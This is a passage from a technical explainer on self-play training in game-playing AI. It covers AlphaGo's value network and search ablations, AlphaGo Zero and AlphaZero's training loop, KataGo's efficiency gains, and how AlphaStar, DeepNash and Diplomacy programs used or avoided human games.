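If the network outputs 0.3, the error is +0.7 when the player wins (+1) and −1.3 when the player loses (−1). These errors balance when the player wins 65% of the time, which makes the average result $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.3$. The output therefore settles at the average result across positions that the network can't tell apart.

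The team first trained the network on human games from the KGS server. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The network had memorised the games' results instead of learning to evaluate positions.

The value network could memorise the results of human games because many similar positions shared each result. Each game supplied about 180 positions. Neighbouring positions differ by a single stone, and an arrangement of stones in one corner may stay on the board for a hundred moves, so it can identify the game. Once the weights link that arrangement to the result, the network predicts correctly for all the game's later positions, whoever stands better in them. There are only 160,000 results to store, each a win or a loss, and a network of this design has roughly four million weights. The policy network had no such shortcut, because it must predict the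 next move, which changes from one position to the next. Its accuracy was only 2.6 percentage points higher on the training positions than on the test set.

Taking one position from each game removes the problem, but the human collection would then supply only 160,000 examples. Self-play could supply far more. The team generated 30 million games and kept one position from each. Every game had three phases:

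1. The program picked a number $U$ at random between 1 and 450 and drew the first $U - 1$ moves from the supervised policy.
2. It played one legal move completely at random.
3. It drew all remaining moves from the self-play policy until the game ended.

The position kept for training was the one right after the random move. The first two phases make the positions more varied. They don't distort the results, because the self-play policy chooses every move from the kept position onwards, as the definition of $v^p$ requires. The random move probably also helped because a search has to evaluate positions after moves that no strong player would make.

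Training took a week on 50 graphics processors and used 50 million batches of 32 positions, so each position came up about fifty times. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The gap between training and test error fell from 0.18 with human games to 0.008 with self-play, which is evidence against memorisation. The test errors of 0.37 and 0.234 are not directly comparable, because the first was measured on positions from human games and the second on positions from self-play.

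A year later, DeepMind found that human games can train a value output without this trouble. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a single network on KGS games to predict both the move and the winner, and gave errors about the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight. The shared layers then learned mostly from predicting moves, and the network did not overfit to the game results.

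To test the 2016 value network on human play, the team took positions from expert games and compared its forecasts with the average result of 100 playouts. The network was consistently more accurate than playouts by AlphaGo's fast rollout policy. It was nearly as accurate as playouts by the self-play policy while using 15,000 times less computation.

### Combining the parts in the search

Maddison and colleagues had already put a policy network into a Monte Carlo tree search in 2014. With 100,000 playouts per move, the search beat the same network without search in 87% of games. AlphaGo added the value network. When its search reached a new position $s_L$, it combined two estimates:

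$$V(s_L) = (1 - \lambda)\, v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda\, z_L$$

Here $z_L$ is the result of one playout from that position by the rollout policy, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that result. AlphaGo used $\lambda = 0.5$. If the value network outputs 0.4, the estimate is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$ when the playout ends in a loss and $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$ when it ends in a win. One playout gives little information, but the search averages over many as it returns to the same part of the tree.

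The networks were far slower than the rest of the search, so AlphaGo ran them on graphics processors while ordinary processors continued searching and playing out games. It added a position to the tree only after the search had visited the move leading there about 40 times. Until the policy network's output arrived, a faster policy based on small patterns of stones supplied temporary priors.

Silver and colleagues removed AlphaGo's main parts in turn and ran a tournament among the resulting versions, which all used the same hardware and had five seconds per move. Versions without the policy network kept the temporary priors throughout.

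| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes | No | No (no search) | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

The full version won at least 95% of its games against each of the others. The ratings cover only three settings of the mixture (0, 0.5 and 1), so they show that an even mixture beats either source alone, but not that 0.5 is the best setting.

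With the policy network in place, playouts alone did better than the value network alone, even though the value network had judged expert positions more accurately. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two complement each other. The value network only approximates the outcome of games between strong players. A playout uses weaker moves, but it reaches a finished board that the rules score exactly. The two methods therefore make errors for different reasons, and averaging their results can reduce those errors.

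The table also helps separate the contributions of human games and self-play. Self-play contributed to the search only through the value network. The self-play policy, though strong, took no part in the search. The priors came from the supervised policy, and the rollout policy had also learned from human games. The version without a value network therefore used no self-play training, but its rating of 2,416 was already nearly 500 points above that of Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs, at 1,929. Adding the value network raised the rating by another 474 points.

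### Why the weaker policy guided the search better

AlphaGo played better with priors from the supervised policy than with priors from the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy beat the supervised one in four games out of five. The team wrote that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move.

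The two training formulas spread probability differently. Suppose two moves win 52% and 50% of games, and strong players choose each half the time. Supervised learning settles at a probability of 0.5 for each. Policy-gradient training keeps raising the better move's logit as long as its average result exceeds the overall average, and that difference disappears only when the move has almost all the probability.

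This improves a program that plays without search, but during a search, a move with a very low prior can go unexamined for a long time. Search helps most when the policy's first choice is wrong, and a policy that concentrates on one move makes such errors harder to correct. Networks trained on human games cover the alternatives well. Maddison and colleagues found the expert's move among their network's ten most probable moves in 94% of positions.

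This explanation is a conjecture, which Silver and colleagues qualify with "presumably". It could be tested by flattening the self-play policy's probabilities until they were as spread out as the supervised policy's, and then comparing the two policies in the search. Silver and colleagues report no such experiment, and they give no figures for how much worse the search did with the self-play policy. Settings such as the exploration constant may also have suited one policy better than the other.

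The value network, by contrast, worked better in AlphaGo when it was trained on games by the self-play policy than on games by the supervised policy. That fits its purpose, since its forecasts should be based on strong play, while the priors only need to include the strong moves among those worth examining.

### Matches against programs and people

Running on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the Go programs Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GnuGo. When its opponents started with a four-stone handicap, which amounts to several free moves, AlphaGo still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A version running on many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

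The larger version played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, in October 2015. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. They also played five informal games with much less time per player, and Fan Hui won two of them. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. During the match, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue did when it beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

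Five months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) calls it the first program to defeat a world champion at Go. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators, and Lee won the fourth game after his own celebrated move 78. Ten years later, even the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took a two-stone handicap against a strong program, KataGo. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he won the match 2–1 in Seoul in July 2026.

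The version of AlphaGo that played Lee was rated 3,739 in a later DeepMind tournament, compared with 3,144 for the version that had beaten Fan Hui. Its networks were larger and had trained for longer, and it ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, which evaluated positions faster. The team also changed the value network's training games, and the ratings don't show how much each change contributed. The earlier value network had trained on games in which the policy network chose moves without search, while the new one trained on fast games played by the full program, including search. It therefore learned to predict the results of stronger play, which improved the search, and the improved search could generate better games for the next round of training. The team repeated this cycle several times, and Silver and colleagues describe it in the AlphaGo Zero paper as a first step towards learning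 without human games.

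## How does a network learn from self-play alone?

AlphaGo Zero learned its policy and value outputs from games that the full program, including its search, played against itself. It used no human games. Its network started from random weights, and people supplied only the rules of Go and a network design suited to a square grid. AlphaZero used almost the same procedure.

### The training loop

Training repeats a cycle of five steps:

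1. Search. In the current position $s$, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search guided by the current network. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move and AlphaZero 800.
2. Play. The program turns the visit counts into probabilities $\pi$ and uses them to choose a move for whichever side is to play.
3. Score. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For every position, the program stores $s$, $\pi$ and $z$, with $z$ seen from the side of the player to move.
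4. Train. The training procedure draws positions at random from recent games and adjusts the weights. The policy output $\mathbf{p}$ moves towards $\pi$, and the value output $v$ moves towards $z$.
5. Repeat. The new weights guide the searches in the next games.

The visit counts become probabilities by the formula

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is called the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are proportional to the visits, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 the most visited move takes everything.

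The loss, the quantity that training reduces, has three terms:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log p(a \mid s) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The third is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It discourages large weights, which makes memorising harder.

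Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an 800-visit search then spends most of its visits on B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability $p$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Visits | 200 | 560 | 40 |
| Target $\pi$ | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Gradient on the logit, $p - \pi$ | 0.25 | −0.40 | 0.15 |
| Probability after a step of size 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

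The cross-entropy is about 1.10 and would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network matched the target exactly. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so B's logit rises and the other two fall. If the value output was 0.1, the first term of the loss adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$ when the player to move went on to win, or 1.21 when that player lost.

The cross-entropy term is the supervised formula with a whole distribution in place of one expert move, and it does not contain the game's result. AlphaGo's policy-gradient training made every move of a won game more probable, including blunders. With the cross-entropy term, each position has a target from its own search. The result affects the policy only indirectly, by training the value output, which later searches use, and the layers that the policy and value outputs share.

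### Why the visit counts are a better target

The network computes its policy output in a single pass on the current position, while the search applies the same network to hundreds of later positions. The policy may not account for a capture three moves ahead, but the network may still evaluate the board correctly once the stones are gone. The search then uses that evaluation to update its estimate of the move that allowed the capture. When a line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

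Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the visit counts compute. As a search proceeds, the share of visits that each move receives approaches the distribution $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a y_a Q_a - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, y), \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $c$ is the exploration constant of the search, $N$ is the total number of visits, and KL measures how far $y$ departs from the prior $p$. The visits are therefore a compromise between the averages $Q$ from the search and the network's first guess, $p$. The solution is $y_a = \lambda p_a / (\alpha - Q_a)$, where $\alpha$ makes the shares add up to 1. As $N$ grows, $\lambda$ shrinks and the prior has less influence.

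With $c = 1$, the split of 200, 560 and 40 visits corresponds to averages of about 0.10 for A, 0.155 for B and 0.03 for C. B's lead over A is less than three percentage points of winning probability, yet it more than doubles B's share. If the search had stopped after 50 visits with the same averages, the shares would have been about 46%, 43% and 11%, much closer to the network's own guess. If training brings the network all the way to the 800-visit target, the next search of the position will give B about 88%, so repeating the loop amplifies small differences, as long as they are real.

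Even after training, a network plays much better with search than without it. In Silver and colleagues' final tournament, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and its network alone was rated 3,055. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured the same effect in a much smaller chess network. On a scale tied to Stockfish, the network was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000.

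### When search does not improve the target

Trudeau and Bowling (2023) state in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. If the value output overrates the positions after a move, search visits that move more often and the policy learns the mistake. Game results have to correct it, when the program plays the move and loses, and training then lowers the value output for those positions. Positions that self-play never reaches get no such correction, which is one way blind spots can survive.

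At the start of training, the network's value output is meaningless. The only information comes from the results of finished games, so the network can first learn to evaluate positions near the end, where the result depends least on later random moves. Searches that reach those positions then produce better moves slightly earlier in the game, and the network gradually learns to evaluate positions further from the end.

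A search can also be too short. Grill and colleagues note that a strong move found late in the search may need many more visits before the visit counts reflect its strength, and that a move with no visits can't improve its share however good it is. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero isn't guaranteed to improve the policy when it runs few simulations. A variant called Gumbel AlphaZero addresses this. According to *MiniZero* (2023), it samples a handful of candidate moves, repeatedly drops the worse half, and builds the training target from the moves' values instead of their visits.

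In Braun's experiments, one version of the program predicted how much search each position needed and searched the easy ones less. With about the same total search effort, its training targets were closer to those of a deep search, but the networks it trained were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker. More than a third of the positions got only about 36% of the normal search on average. Braun suggests that these short searches mostly repeated the network's own prediction, so the network learned little from them.

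### Keeping the games varied

If both sides always played the most visited move, the program would play nearly the same game over and over. AlphaGo Zero had two sources of variety. For the first 30 moves of each game, it drew moves in proportion to their visits ($\tau = 1$), and only then switched to the most visited move. It also added noise to the priors at the root of every search:

$$P(s,a) = 0.75\, p(a \mid s) + 0.25\, \eta_a$$

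where $\eta$ is a random set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. At this setting, most of $\eta$ lands on about a dozen of the legal moves, and on different ones each time. Take a move to which the policy gives a probability of 0.001. If it happens to receive 0.2 of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.05. With $c = 1$, its exploration bonus then reaches 0.6 after about 140 visits to the position instead of 360,000. If the move is bad, the search soon abandons it.

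AlphaGo Zero's developers also guarded against bad training data. The program resigned games that seemed lost to save time, but it played 10% of games to the end so that the developers could keep wrong resignations below 5%. A new network generated training games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network. Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero did not train against a pool of older opponents, and Silver and colleagues report smooth progress without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect.

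### AlphaGo Zero's experiments

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the match conditions used in Seoul, running on 4 of Google's AI chips while the older program used 48.

Self-play accounts for only part of that score, because the network design had also changed. When the team trained four designs on the same self-play games, residual blocks added over 600 Elo compared with the older convolutional layers, and combining policy and value in one network added about another 600.

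A fairer test of self-play kept the design fixed. The network that the team had trained on KGS games had the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, and they tested both on games between professionals:

| Training | Professionals' moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

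The network trained on human games predicted human moves better, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues conclude that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". They also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting the winners of professional games, but in their table the self-play network has the lower error. Self-play also supplied far more games, so the two networks' training data differed in more than whether humans or machines played the games.

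A second run trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, over 29 million games. This version of AlphaGo Zero then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. Master used the same kind of network and the same learning method, but its training began with human games, and it kept AlphaGo's hand-made input features and quick playouts.

### What AlphaGo Zero learned, and when

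Silver and colleagues published games from several stages of the three-day run. At 3 hours the program focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. Every stone left on the board counts as a point under the scoring rule used in training, so capturing was presumably a good way to beat an opponent that played almost at random. At 19 hours its play took account of life and death, influence and territory. A game from 70 hours had several battles at once and ended in a half-point win for White.

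The team also searched the training games for joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals have developed over generations. AlphaGo Zero discovered five common ones by itself. The corner sequence it played most often changed as it improved. After 10 hours of training, that sequence contained a weak move. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals often play this sequence too, but the program later switched to a variation that people had not played.

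The network learned ladders much later in training than other basic knowledge, although human beginners learn them early. The paper doesn't give the hour at which this happened or explain the delay. One likely reason is that a ladder works only if every move of a long chase is right, so a search with a weak policy seldom follows one to its end. The first AlphaGo didn't have this problem because its input included planes that marked which moves would work as ladder captures or escapes.

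All of this evidence comes from the moves the program played. Researchers have separately studied when concepts become readable inside AlphaZero's network during its chess training.

### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero removed several parts that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which is not valid in chess. Its value output covered only wins and losses, while AlphaZero's predicts an average result that includes draws. AlphaZero also dropped the test matches between old and new networks. A single network kept training, and its latest weights always generated the self-play games. The settings were the same for all three games except for the noise parameter, which Silver and colleagues made smaller for games with more legal moves.

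| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise parameter | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time to overtake a reference program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version) |
| Final match of 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

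The final matches were against Stockfish, the shogi champion program Elmo, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The short training times depended on 5,000 of Google's chips generating games in parallel.

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but Leela Chess Zero, a public project begun in 2018, rebuilt its method for chess. It followed Leela Zero, a similar project for Go. Volunteers' computers download the current network, have it play games against itself and send the records to a central server. The server trains the next network on the visit counts and results, then distributes it. Some of Leela's largest transformers, including BT4, learned from stored games that other Leela networks had played, so their targets still come from search and self-play, but by a different network.

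### KataGo's savings

Wu (2019) introduced KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* and asked how much of AlphaZero's computation was necessary. Like AlphaZero, KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games. Its main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, or about 1.4 processor-years, while ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, needed about 74 processor-years. KataGo was also stronger, winning 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both used the same number of simulations.

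One of Wu's changes resolves a conflict between the two training targets. The value output learns from one noisy result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy needs long searches, because short ones barely change the prior move probabilities. KataGo therefore searches a random quarter of the moves with 600 visits and the rest with 100, later raised to 1,000 and 200, and trains only on positions that had the long search. The initial settings average 225 visits per move. Compared with using 600 visits for every move, the same computation yields 2.7 times as many finished games and two thirds as many policy targets.

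KataGo also learns more from each game by predicting the final score and which player will own each point of the board at the end. If a player lost because a group in one corner died, the result alone doesn't show where the game was lost. The ownership targets place the prediction error in that corner, so the network should need fewer games to find the cause.

Wu also brought back some hand-made inputs, among them planes that mark stones an opponent can capture in a ladder and moves that start a successful one. To measure the changes, Wu removed them one at a time in training runs of about two days:

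| Removed from KataGo | Elo lost | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 190 | 1.65× |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60× |
| Ladder and other Go-specific inputs, with two small endgame rules | 161 | 1.55× |
| Mixed long and short searches | 87 | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30× |
| Forced visits with target pruning | 53 | 1.25× |

Global pooling computes averages and maxima over the whole board and feeds them back to every point, which makes up for the short reach of convolutional filters. Forced visits guarantee a minimum number of visits to every root move the search has tried. For a move with a prior of 0.05 in a 600-visit search, the minimum is about eight. Pruning then subtracts the forced visits from the training target unless the move turned out well, so the network doesn't learn to favor moves that were searched only for exploration.

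The factors multiply to about 9.1. Wu thinks this is too low, because the effects of several changes were still growing when the test runs ended. Wu removed all the Go-specific features together, so the effect of the ladder planes alone is unknown.

### Choosing where to start, and other recent gains

AlphaZero begins every training game from the opening position, so a strong program spends much of its time on positions that it already plays well. Trudeau and Bowling had their program start many games from positions it had seen before, chosen at random. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, choose positions that the program has misjudged. For position $s_t$ in a game that ended at step $T$ with result $z$, they define the regret as

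$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t} \sum_{i=t}^{T} \left(V_i - z\right)^2$$

where $V_i$ is the search's value for the move played at step $i$. The regret is high if the search stayed wrong about the result for much of the remaining game. An extra output of the network learns to rank positions by regret, including positions that occurred only inside a search tree. The program keeps the 100 highest and starts half of its games from them. A position's regret falls as the program learns to handle it, and other positions then take its place.

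With small networks and the same number of training positions, this method beat plain AlphaZero by 76 Elo in 9 × 9 Go, 70 in 10 × 10 Othello and 84 in the board game Hex. Tsai and colleagues also continued training a strong 9 × 9 Go network that initially won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of equal size. Its win rate rose to 78.2% with regret-guided starts, compared with 70.2% with ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2% with starts from random past positions. The extra output slowed training of that network by about 3%. They have not yet tested the method on the full 19 × 19 board.

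*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) saves time in the search itself. Its search divides the simulations among the moves in advance, according to the priors, so that the network can evaluate all positions at the same depth in one batch. It then works back from the ends of the tree, using the formula that Grill and colleagues derived. This search cannot shift simulations towards moves that start to look good, but in Connect-4, Othello and the pencil game Dots and Boxes it trained equally good networks in about a third of the time.

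Braun's chess program used such methods on modest hardware. Starting from random weights, it played 3.25 million games in two and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. About half of the games began from earlier positions where the search had found a promising alternative that the program had not played. Braun also tried KataGo's mixture of long and short searches but dropped it. The short searches used 43% of the computation and produced no policy targets, and Braun saw no sign that the additional games made up for this. Chess games are shorter than Go games and often have clearer outcomes, so game results were already less scarce.

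## When do human games still help once self-play is available?

AlphaGo's search worked better with a policy trained on human games, but AlphaGo Zero later became much stronger without human games. DeepMind's StarCraft program, however, used human games throughout its training, and in the board game Diplomacy, a program that learned only from self-play did poorly when playing with people.

### Why results in Go and chess may not carry over

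Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, meaning the players' interests are exactly opposed. Every such game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a balanced game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that sound self-play methods converge to such strategies. Self-play could therefore solve any finite game of this kind with enough computing power and memory, and human games can only reduce the amount it needs.

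How much computation human games save depends on the game. Hidden information makes search difficult, because the value of a position depends on things the player can't see. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before play begins. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible arrangements at $10^{66}$, compared with about $10^3$ possible pairs of cards in poker. Good play also has to be partly random, because opponents can exploit a player who always bluffs or never does.

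The number of possible actions matters too. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, while StarCraft II offers about $10^{26}$ choices at each step. If a good plan needs a long series of unusual choices, a network that starts from random play may never carry it out and so never learn that it works.

When several players have partly shared interests, self-play can fail even with unlimited computation, because it can settle on a convention that no human uses. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable if everyone follows the same rule, but a driver trained under one rule is dangerous under the other.

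### AlphaStar's three uses of human games

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and each sees only part of the map. The game is zero-sum, so the main difficulty is finding good strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it does worse than before, so training discourages it from building them. It would learn that aircraft are useful only if it built them and used them well over thousands of steps, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

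AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that they describe, therefore used human games in three ways:

1. Supervised start. The network learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, all by people in the top 22%, and then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players. This imitator already ranked above 84% of human players.
2. Penalty for leaving human play. Reinforcement learning then trained the network to win, but subtracted a penalty that grew as its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's.
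3. Strategies to follow. In some training games, AlphaStar received a summary of one human player's strategy, such as the first 20 units and buildings that the player made. It earned extra reward for following that strategy.

The opponents came from a league. AlphaStar had a main network for each of the game's three playable races, and frozen copies of these networks joined the league as they improved. About half of a main network's games were against past players, which it met with probability proportional to

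$$\left(1 - P[\text{A beats B}]\right)^k$$

where A is the network in training, B is the frozen opponent, and $k$ sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With $k = 2$, A would meet an opponent that it beats half the time 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time.

The league also contained networks called exploiters, some trained to beat the current main networks and others to beat the whole league. Training against exploiters helped correct the main networks' weaknesses. The training procedure periodically reset exploiters to the imitator's weights, which brought human strategies back into the league. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players with all three races.

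### How much the human games contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the uses of human games in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and no exploiters. In this table, each of the last two versions adds something to the version above it:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitator's weights | 1,020 |
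| Plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| Plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

This scale assigns 0 to a program that never acts. StarCraft's easiest built-in opponent is rated 418 and its "elite" one 603. The version trained without human games was therefore weaker than the easiest built-in opponent.

Reinforcement learning from the imitator's weights added only 84 points to imitation alone, which corresponds to an expected score of 62% against the imitator. The penalty for departing from human play added another 380 points. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the network near human play, rather than from its initial weights. A likely reason is that a network without the penalty soon stops using most of the strategies it has imitated, and then can't improve them.

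Every reinforcement learning run had the same limit of $10^{10}$ steps, so the comparison is fair in the amount of self-play. It doesn't show that self-play alone would fail with a much longer run, or with settings chosen for a random start. The league also mattered, though less, with the addition of both kinds of exploiter raising the rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

### What other programs used instead

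OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 without imitating human games, but its developers built their knowledge of the game into its design. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight over a map that each team sees only in part, and a game takes about 20,000 decisions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding more than wins was important for successful training. They used their knowledge of the game to choose other events to reward, such as collecting resources. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy, and the program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

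OpenAI Five also relied heavily on computation. Its training lasted ten months and used about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although this count includes 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. A second training run with the final design used a fifth of the computation and produced a version that beat the original in over 98% of games. Copies of one network controlled the five heroes on a team and had nearly the same view of the game, so they had no trouble sharing conventions.

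DeepNash, the Stratego program by Perolat and colleagues, used neither human games nor search. Its training modifies the reward for an action $a$ to

$$r - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent's penalty counts as a bonus for the player, which keeps the game zero-sum. The modified game has a single point where learning comes to rest, while ordinary self-play can circle around the equilibrium forever. Once the policy is close to that point, it becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

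Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. When the reference policy chooses heads 99.9% of the time, the first round of learning ends with one player choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. The policies converge to the equilibrium over further rounds. AlphaStar's penalty has a similar form, but AlphaStar keeps the policy trained to imitate humans as its reference, while DeepNash replaces its reference with its own later policies. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website, which put it third on the site's all-time list.

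Such training has since become cheap for some games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, which learned Stratego from scratch for a few thousand dollars. It combines self-play with search and a second network that estimates what the hidden pieces are. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, trained using only wins and losses as rewards. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, since players only move armies between adjacent squares, but the result shows that hidden information and real-time play don't in themselves make human games necessary.

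### Diplomacy and the problem of conventions

Diplomacy is a game for seven players on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. All players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support the move of any other unit, including another player's, but the support counts only if it matches the move exactly. Players therefore have to cooperate to make progress, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must infer each other's plans from the moves. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders each turn.

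Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. To search the enormous number of possible orders, DORA takes promising combinations, randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeps changes that do better. In its first test, a two-player version with France against Austria, DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. DORA therefore reached superhuman play in this version without human data, despite the number of possible orders.

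The results were different in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another, so the single copy would score one seventh, or 14.3%, if the two programs were equally good. SearchBot is an earlier program built on human games. The "human start" version was trained like DORA, but started from networks that had learned from human games.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
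|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA used the same method and differed only in their random numbers, yet each did badly among copies of the other. This is probably because each had settled on its own conventions, for instance about which unit attacks and which supports. If the runs had differed only in strength, the stronger one should have scored above 14.3% among copies of the weaker one.

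Starting from human games helps, but further self-play can undo the benefit. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then continued with self-play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that cooperation then broke down. The best version in the table that started from human games took its candidate orders from a fixed, human-trained policy during training, and the team stopped the training early.

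### Staying close to human play

Jacob and colleagues instead wrote closeness to human play into the goal of the search. Let $\tau$ be a policy that imitates people and $Q(a)$ the expected reward of action $a$. The program looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so $Q(a) - \lambda \log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ must be equal for all actions. Solving for $\pi$ gives

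$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

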